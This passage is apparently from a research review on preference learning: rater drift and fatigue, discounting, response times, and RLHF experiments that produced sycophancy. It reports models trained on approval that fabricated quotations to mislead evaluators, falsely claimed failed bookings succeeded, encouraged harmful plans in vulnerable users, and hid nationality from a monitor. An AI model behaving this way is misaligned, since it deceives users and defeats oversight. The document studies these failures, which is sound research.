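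Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are most concerned about psychological strain in raters. Reports on content moderation describe workers who see violent material repeatedly, under time pressure and with little support. The companies that employ these workers may also employ people to compare chatbot replies, and some of those comparisons involve abuse or self-harm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strained raters favour replies that validate the user's feelings immediately and leave practical advice until later.

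They propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but have not measured any effect. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot replies. The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater will like unconditional validation more as their total exposure to distressing content grows. Testing this requires records of individual raters, which outsiders don't have.

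Their proposed audit examines the trained models instead. It samples at least five replies to each of 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and ambiguous safety cases. Software then measures features such as how early a reply validates the user and how many sentences validate rather than redirect. If the hypothesis is right, the excess validation should appear mainly on the distressing prompts.

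The planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available language model. GPT-4o, not people, judged the newly generated comparisons used in Tulu's preference training, so the pilot could show whether the measurements work but not whether strain affects human raters.

A company with timestamps and rater identities could check more directly whether votes change during a session or after a series of distressing prompts, controlling for changes in topic, model and instructions. Accuracy on held-out votes wouldn't reveal the problem if the same strained raters supplied those votes.

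### How often raters change their answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of chatbot replies to questions they had previously asked, then judge the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one reply much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers used only the "much better" votes to build and test their reward model.

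Raters can change their answers even when their preferences don't drift. A rater with a fixed preference who picks reply A with probability p will give the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.8 this is 68%, so the Boltzmann rule predicts that the rater will give two different answers to the same comparison 32% of the time.

Researchers need more than two answers to the same question to separate drift from noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved harder trade-offs.

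Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate logistic model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. Pure noise would make the models disagree equally at any distance, so this is better evidence that some people's judgements drifted. For people with unstable answers and models, prediction errors were 5–16% higher than for stable people and grew with time. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others changed without a clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow a considered change of mind but ignore changes caused by fatigue, and that it can't tell which has happened from choices alone.

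Scientists also revise their ratings. In Zhang, Wang and Chen's *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), 63 researchers rated ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. One human-written idea appeared in both. The reliability of its overall rating was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings, and a typical person's rating had to change by more than about 4.4 points out of 10 to confidently count as a real change. The weights researchers gave to criteria such as originality and clarity stayed stable.

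Zhang and colleagues used a first wave of ratings to tune a system that selects AI-generated ideas. Its ideas in the second wave seemed better, but the gain disappeared when the researchers subtracted the change in ratings of an idea rated in both waves. That idea's average rating rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.12 to 1.01) included zero. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that such gains are unreliable than that raters' standards drift in general.

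Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest that some ratings don't reflect any preference. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the content gave no basis for a preference, and 14 as preferences that people had constructed on the spot. Because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings, these counts don't measure how common inconsistency is.

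They also found that in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half did. Part of this gap may be an artifact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but it is still unclear whether such filtering produces better reward models.

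People's broad wishes seem to last longer. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92% of 530 people agreed that a description of ideal AI behaviour they had written roughly 22 months earlier still represented their preferences. Seeing their own words may have encouraged them to agree, and someone can keep the same general wish while voting differently on particular replies. Descriptive judgements can be steadier too. When annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) re-rated how similar two replies were after a delay, no rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale.

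### Giving recent votes more weight

A response-prediction model can follow drift only through new votes, and a developer who simply adds them to the old ones gets an average of past and present. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose discounting the old votes. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model and instead treats a reply's score as

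score = τ × log(probability under the trained model / probability under a reference model)

plus a constant for each prompt, where τ sets how strongly training keeps the model near the reference. It puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry loss. NS-DPO multiplies the loss on each comparison by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the current time step, t is the step at which the rater voted, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest votes have a weight of 1, and as γ approaches 1 the method becomes ordinary DPO.

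Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time for 80 steps and 20% of the time for the next 20, with the same number of votes at each step. The table shows what a discounted model would learn about this pair. The last column gives the number of equally weighted steps that would provide the same precision.

| γ | Weighted preference for A | Score difference | Effective number of steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
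| 1 (no discounting) | 60% | 0.41 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 38% | −0.50 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 26% | −1.04 | 19 |
| Latest preference | 20% | −1.39 | – |

Stronger discounting brings the model closer to current opinion but leaves it with less data. Son and colleagues derive a discount factor γ that balances these effects, assuming the developer knows a limit on the total change in the true parameters. For a simplified class of policies, the method's expected shortfall in reward is at most proportional to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, whereas standard methods for unchanging rewards need four times as much.

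They tested the method in four settings:

- **Synthetic choices.** The true preferences had eight parameters, which stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated gradually for the next 33, and then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO ended well ahead of DPO. A method that discarded old data altogether reached similar accuracy but took more training.
- **Opinion surveys.** The researchers gradually shifted answers from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time.
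- **A sudden change of judge.** One reward model labelled the early comparisons and another labelled the later ones. NS-DPO's advantage over the standard methods reached about 20 percentage points when the two judges disagreed strongly and the change came late.
- **From helpfulness to safety.** The labels moved from a helpfulness score to a safety score. NS-DPO's advantage was over 10 points when the change was gradual.

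The last three settings used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that the model could learn the drift, hardly helped in the survey test. When there was no drift, NS-DPO matched DPO.

All the drift was simulated. The test labels came from the newest preferences, so giving recent votes more weight was correct by design. For the helpfulness and safety data, Son and colleagues set γ with a formula that used the time step of the change, which a developer wouldn't normally know. The formula gives γ ≈ 0.91 for a change at step 51 and γ ≈ 0.76 for a change at step 81.

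Discounting also assumes that the latest votes are the ones to follow. If the last 20 steps came from tired raters, ordinary DPO would lower the score difference from 0.85 to 0.41, and NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 would lower it to −0.50. Son and colleagues say they treat present preferences as the most important, which corresponds to Carroll and colleagues' privileged reward. The model is fixed once deployed, so its users gradually come to depend on their past preferences.

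### Response time as a second signal

Recent votes are few, so developers want to learn more from each one. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to infer a new person's reward function from a handful of that person's comparisons without retraining. They describe each reply by a list of features and assume its score is a weighted sum of them, so inferring the reward function means finding the person's weights.

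Sun and colleagues first prove that a simple one-layer transformer can fail at this when it sees only votes, even with unlimited data. The network summarises a person by averaging the feature differences, each multiplied by +1 or −1 for the vote. This summary is a curved function of the person's weights, because vote probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. The network then applies one fixed linear transformation to the summary, which cannot undo the curve for everyone. Sun and colleagues say that response times restore identifiability, but the failure comes from the network's design. Under the Bradley-Terry model, ordinary logistic regression could recover the weights from enough varied votes.

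Response times help because people tend to decide faster when the difference is larger, as in the tilted-bar experiment that Xing used. The drift-diffusion model from psychology describes a decision as a random walk. Evidence starts at zero and moves on average by d per unit of time, where d is the score difference between the two replies. The person chooses when it reaches +½ or −½. If z is +1 or −1 for the choice and t is the time taken, then

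average z = tanh(d/2)
average t = tanh(d/2) / (2d)

so that d = ½ × (average z) / (average t).

| Score difference d | Share choosing the better reply | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.12 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.06 |

When the difference in reward between two options grows from 4 to 8, raters' votes barely change, but their average response time halves. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error from votes alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when the learner also uses response times. They tested their method on image preferences. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) also estimates preferences from the ratio of average choice to average time, but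 doesn't require this model of decisions.

Sun and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. For each comparison, average the votes and the response times of several people who share the same weights, and divide one average by the other.
2. Multiply the result by the difference in features between the two replies, and average over all the comparisons.
3. During training, learn a matrix that corrects for features that vary together.
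4. For a new group, compute the same average from their examples and use the matrix to predict the strength of their preference on a new pair.

GPT-2, a small language model, was trained with and without response times. In the simulated test, the new people's weights came from a distribution not used in training. The real data came from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. The table shows accuracy with 16 examples per test.

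| Test | Votes only | Votes and response times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated people like those in training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated people unlike those in training | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, people like those in training | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Food choices, held-out group | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The simulated response times came from the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes, so the smaller gain on food choices is probably a better guide. Both tests were on new people, not the same people at a later date. A developer could apply the method to drifting preferences by giving it only a person's latest comparisons, but Sun and colleagues didn't test this. They also note that response times may be hard to measure reliably.

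### Attributing a change to its cause

Fatigue can distort response times as well as votes. Suppose the true score difference is 1, but a hurried rater decides when the evidence reaches ±¼ instead of ±½. The rater then picks the better reply only 62% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a difference of 0.5. The rater also answers faster, so the response-time formula gives a difference of 2. A human model that lets the threshold vary can use both numbers, because under drift-diffusion the true difference is the square root of their product, √(0.5 × 2) = 1. If the rater's preference had weakened to 0.5 and the threshold had stayed at ±½, both formulas would have given 0.5.

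Goal inference has an advantage of this kind over response prediction when judgements drift, as long as its human model separates the possible causes. In the example where the preference for A falls from 70% to 20%, the same votes could have at least three explanations:

| Explanation | Score difference to train on | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters were tired | 0.85 | The same raters prefer A again after a rest |
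| Raters learned that A contains an error | −1.39 | Rested raters who hadn't known about the error switch when they see it |
| Raters' tastes changed | −1.39 or 0.85, depending on which tastes count | Neither rest nor information reverses the change |

A response-prediction model fitted to all the votes gives 0.41 in each case. It can predict later votes well if its developer keeps buying fresh labels, but it will fit changes caused by fatigue as readily as corrections. A goal-inference model with a fixed goal and Boltzmann noise also gives 0.41, because it too treats the change as random error. One that allows for changing goals but not for fatigue would attribute the effects of fatigue to a change in goals.

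Developers can get some of the missing evidence with little extra work by repeating questions. Keswani and colleagues' design repeats a comparison within a session and again in later sessions, which lets a developer measure the usual amount of noise. If raters agree with themselves 90% of the time within an hour but 70% of the time a month later, noise of the usual size can't explain the difference. Repeating comparisons at the beginning and end of a shift would test for fatigue in the same way. Neither check shows whether raters who changed their minds learned something or came to want something else, so the developer would also have to ask them why.

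## Experiments that train language models on human approval

Drift causes errors in a reward model that don't depend on the policy. Training a policy on approval also pushes it to find errors, because it is rewarded as much for a reply that a rater approves by mistake as for a good one. Several research groups have trained language models on real or simulated approval, then checked the approved replies against an independent standard. None of them trained a goal-inference model for comparison, so any claim about how one would have performed is still a prediction from theory.

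### Whether raters prefer agreement

A model can win approval it hasn't earned by agreeing with the person giving it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for agreement in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They described replies by their features and used a logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects the chance that raters choose a reply. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthful replies also had an advantage, all else being equal.

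However, users are often right, so a preference for agreement can also be a preference for correct replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. A language model graded each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and labelled the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on. On 299 examples, it matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time on whether agreement was inappropriate. The researchers applied this method to three datasets, including Community Alignment, which collects comparisons from people in five countries.

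| Dataset | Preferred reply agrees more | Both agree equally | Preferred reply agrees less | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, it was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. So raters don't always prefer flattery, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a reward model to reward agreement in general.

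A goal-inference model might treat the same votes as coming from people who want correct replies but sometimes don't know what is correct. This would require information about which claims are false. A developer with that information could instead give more weight to the comparisons where the user is wrong, which is close to what Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend and doesn't require modelling raters' goals or knowledge.

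### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training turns a preference for agreement into behaviour. As in the example about strained raters, ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(k × score), before rescaling, where the optimisation pressure k is 1/λ. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let agreement be 1 if a reply endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

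change in agreement = covariance of agreement and exp(k × score) / average of exp(k × score)

where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's replies. The covariance is positive if agreeing replies tend to get larger multipliers than correcting ones. Under weak pressure, all that matters is which kind of reply has the higher average score.

Suppose a user thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. The starting model agrees 20% of the time, and raters choose an agreeing reply over a correction 73% of the time, so agreeing replies score 1 and corrections score 0. With k = 1, the covariance between agreement and the multiplier is 0.27 and the average multiplier is 1.34, so agreement rises by 0.27 / 1.34, or 20 percentage points.

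| Pressure k | Multiplier for agreeing replies | Share of replies that agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 83% |

The raters' preference is 73% in every row. A starting model that is confident of the right answer changes much less. For example, if it agreed only 1% of the time, k = 1 would raise that to 2.7%.

Strong optimization pressure can make a model agree more often even when agreeing replies score lower on average. Suppose corrections always score 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth is so charming that it scores 5. Agreeing replies then average only 0.5, and weak training (k = 0.1) reduces agreement slightly, from 20% to 19%. Stronger training (k = 1) favors the charming replies so heavily that agreement rises to 59%.

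If a reward model fits the raters' votes exactly, the average score gap across pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply. The model can therefore favour correction on average even when the agreeing reply wins most pairs. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.11.

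Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added either a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then drew several replies from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more replies made the selected reply sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Because these tests used replies generated for the experiment, they show which replies the reward models favour but not how often real users would encounter the problem.

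Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep agreement at its starting level, so in the example with k = 1 it is 1 and agreement stays at 20%. They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but have not tested it in training. The penalty works like the correction for bias in the length example, except that the starting model's behaviour determines its size. The raters' goals don't imply that 20% is the right amount of agreement with a false claim. The penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false.

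Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when raters judge replies to their own prompts, because they may share any misconception in the prompt. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own prompts, and the 23-point gap on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. But HH-RLHF has the larger gap overall, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on scores from automated judges that followed written rubrics, rather than on human ratings. After 1,000 steps, models trained with rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect. Values chosen at random increased agreement in some cases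 and reduced it in others.

### Evaluators who make more mistakes after training

Training on human approval can lead a model to exploit evaluators even when they want the correct answer rather than agreement. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks where they could check every answer. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

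The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with ordinary RLHF and no instruction to deceive. For the questions, they used two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of such arguments and one to Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests. Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 computing students judged the outputs without knowing whether they came from the model before or after training. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

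| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more correct. After training, evaluators in the first row did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, so they were not trying less hard. Most evaluators got worse (71%, 76% and 90% in the three rows), so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

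Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent and included convincing quotations and statistics that the model had made up. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and they often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one case the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, but only the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test.

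Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, which made them correct more often and, when they were wrong, far less likely to mislead evaluators. This is roughly the most that goal inference could achieve here, since the evaluators clearly want correct answers. The hard part is finding out whether an answer is correct. For the questions, a goal-inference model could compare each quotation with the passage, which the evaluators had no time to read closely. For the programs, it would have to run more tests than people write. Without such checks, a correct account of what evaluators want would not change the scores.

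The evaluators' time limits also matter. People with no time limit supplied the judgements used to train the first reward model. Wen and colleagues don't know how their results would change with more or less capable evaluators. They also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activations. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance in their experiment.

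### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

Paid evaluators are mostly anonymous to the model, while an assistant often knows a good deal about its user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when developers train on users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It would have been costly and possibly unethical to do this with real people, so language models played the users. Training went as follows:

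1. The model replies to simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different openings for these conversations.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate verdicts and doesn't need pairs, makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.
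5. The updated model has new conversations, and the cycle repeats until the ratings stop rising.

The policy thus trains directly on the users' ratings, without a reward model. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had trained for safety, behaved well in nearly all the test conversations.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | Describes a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and rewards support for it | To encourage the user, sometimes with advice on how to go ahead |
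| Booking | Wants a ticket, cannot see that the booking tool failed, and dislikes hearing about errors | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and is happier afterwards if they do | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

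Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considered selling medication from work, and the trained model called the plan clever and explained how to avoid detection.

Not all users would reward such replies, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. The model received background notes suggesting that "gameable" users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans while giving the other 98% proper advice.

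In an invented example, 2% of users are gameable and rate encouragement 9 and careful advice 5, while other users rate them 2 and 7. Giving everyone careful advice earns an average rating of 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 7 = 6.96. Encouraging only the gameable users earns 7.04, and encouraging everyone earns 2.14. The policy with the highest average rating therefore targets the vulnerable group, but it gains only 0.08 over careful advice for everyone, which a developer might take for noise.

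In another version, with equal numbers of users in each group, the notes didn't mention gullibility and the only clue was the user's favourite colour. The model learned to treat people who liked red as gameable. When the opening messages were identical, the model inferred the user's type during the conversation, though less accurately, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

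### Safety data and a judge model

The researchers tried two safeguards. In the first, they mixed standard safety data into every round of training. Even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training data, it reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. The models did score better on safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer.

In the second, GPT-4o-mini checked the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general prompt, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale and using the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying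 about successful bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking. GPT-4o-mini was shown the failed tool call and told that hiding errors from the user was deceptive, but it often missed this subtler behaviour.

Training on gameable users often had no effect on scores in public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so those tests would not have reliably revealed the problem either. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores were the same as before training. When the researchers asked the trained models to reason before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good.

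### How far the 2024 result carries

This evidence is weaker than that of Wen and colleagues because the users were simulated. The booking tool always failed, and Williams and colleagues call parts of their advice setting unrealistic. They claim that such behaviour can emerge if a small minority of real users give feedback of this kind, but they don't estimate how common it would be. They trained over only one or two turns. When they tried up to ten, training was unstable and the harm did not increase significantly, so the experiment does not test Carroll and colleagues' theory about long horizons.

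The models are now old and small, but when Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Google's Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, harmful behaviour again rose sharply. Targeting depends partly on models adjusting to what they know about a user, and newer evidence shows that they do. In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with fixed prompts. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, while long neutral text lowered it slightly. A conversation with a different person also raised it, so part of the effect comes from social context in general. These tests involved no training on user feedback, so they don't show whether a current frontier model trained on thumbs-ups would learn to pick out vulnerable users.

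Goal inference should help most in the booking setting. The user approves because they believe they have a ticket, and the tool's log shows that they don't, so a belief model like Lang and Forré's would treat the approval as approval of real bookings. Goal inference would be harder when the language model talks the user out of the trip, because it would require deciding whether the user changed their mind for good reasons. The judge model had the same information and often got that decision wrong.

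In the therapy setting, a user who asks for help to stop gambling and then rewards encouragement to gamble has expressed two conflicting wishes, and the result depends on which one counts as the goal. A human model that treats requests for help as better evidence than ratings would protect this user, but it would also override a user who has really changed their mind. This is the same choice as the one between Bob's earlier and later selves.

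### Feedback after the consequences

A less ambitious remedy is to give raters the facts before they rate. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) that ordinary feedback rewards a system for raising people's expectations. In their main setting, a customer in a shop needs, say, a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer cannot. The customer asks questions, either buys something or leaves, and then rates the service.

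With hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the customer would find out later, such as whether the television has 8K, before the chatbot is rated. Errors in the simulation don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't raise its rating by making its claims more favourable.

Liang and colleagues define true utility as 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. With ordinary feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One model told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and true utility rose.

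The chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B. A large language model supplied all the feedback used to train them, but 200 people then tried them in ten shopping scenarios.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
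| Regret rate (buyers could return the item) | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

As in the booking setting, a belief model could in principle reach the same result from the immediate ratings. Both methods need the product data, but hindsight simulation also needs a plausible simulation of the outcome, and the belief model needs a correct guess about what the customer believed. Liang and colleagues did not compare the two. The outcome is easy to simulate for a shopping requirement with a yes-or-no answer, but they acknowledge that advice with complicated long-term effects would need a more elaborate simulation.

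Hindsight also doesn't help when the advice changes people's judgement. If the simulated outcome includes Bob coming to believe conspiracy theories, he will then rate it highly, as with final reward. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, users who tried the harmful activity enjoyed it at first, so feedback given soon afterwards would still reward the bad advice.

### Optimising one step at a time

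Another approach limits how far ahead the policy optimises. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, train an agent only on the reward for its current step. To keep it from being short-sighted, an overseer adds an estimate of how useful that step will be later:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval of the step's future usefulness

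In Farquhar and colleagues' method, the overseer must not base approval on what actually happens next. They want the agent to look ahead only in ways that make sense to the overseer. The method puts Christiano's approval-directed agent into practice.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming task and then a program, which was graded by those tests. A language model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 1 point in the first step, and the program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards from both steps, giving 1.6 for thorough tests and 2.0 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's reward, which is 1 either way, so the model has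 no incentive to prefer trivial tests. In the experiment, ordinary training earned more reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each loan from its summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, and a monitor checking for this missed it. For example, it wrote a neutral summary for a Welsh applicant and a more doubtful one for an otherwise identical English applicant. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference, and the decisions were about as good as they could be without using it.

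MONA almost always produces less measured reward than ordinary training, and it rules out good strategies that overseers can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts first took for a mistake. They intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow and don't recommend it for the systems of 2025. MONA also doesn't prevent a single reply from flattering or misleading, because an agent still gains by making its current step look good to the overseer. It would therefore not have stopped the therapy chatbot, whose conversations lasted one turn.

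Farquhar and colleagues object to feedback based on outcomes, including Liang and colleagues' simulated ones. In the loan task, they based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, and the trained model quickly learned to hide the nationality in ways the frozen copy responded to. Liang and colleagues' argument still holds for false claims, because the chatbot can't improve a simulated television by describing it differently. It is weaker when the system's output affects the simulated outcome itself and the rater can't see how. The two methods conflict on whether a rater should see consequences. Seeing them seems clearly better for a shopping chatbot, where they are easy to judge, but when the rater can't follow an agent's plans, a good outcome may result from the trick that the rater needed to catch.

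A goal-inference model would have avoided the trivial tests only if it knew that the overseer wanted thorough tests and could measure coverage. A developer with that knowledge could reward coverage directly. Goal inference might be more useful inside MONA, for interpreting the overseer's approval of a step they have misjudged. Farquhar and colleagues did not test this combination.

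## Observations of deployed assistants trained on user feedback

The training experiments above used fairly small models and simulated many of the users with language models. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on ratings from its real users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because the update had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's two posts explaining the episode give an unusually direct view of how user ratings are used to train a working product.

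### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT models learn from several reward signals at once, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with changes meant to make better use of fresher data and the model's memory of each user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

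An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering reply, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points above the correction. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the correction's combined score is higher by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. At 40%, it is lower by 0.2, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

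OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could tell from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

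Automated tests before release generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Such a test is poor at detecting replies that users approve of by mistake, because the model has been trained on the same kind of approval.

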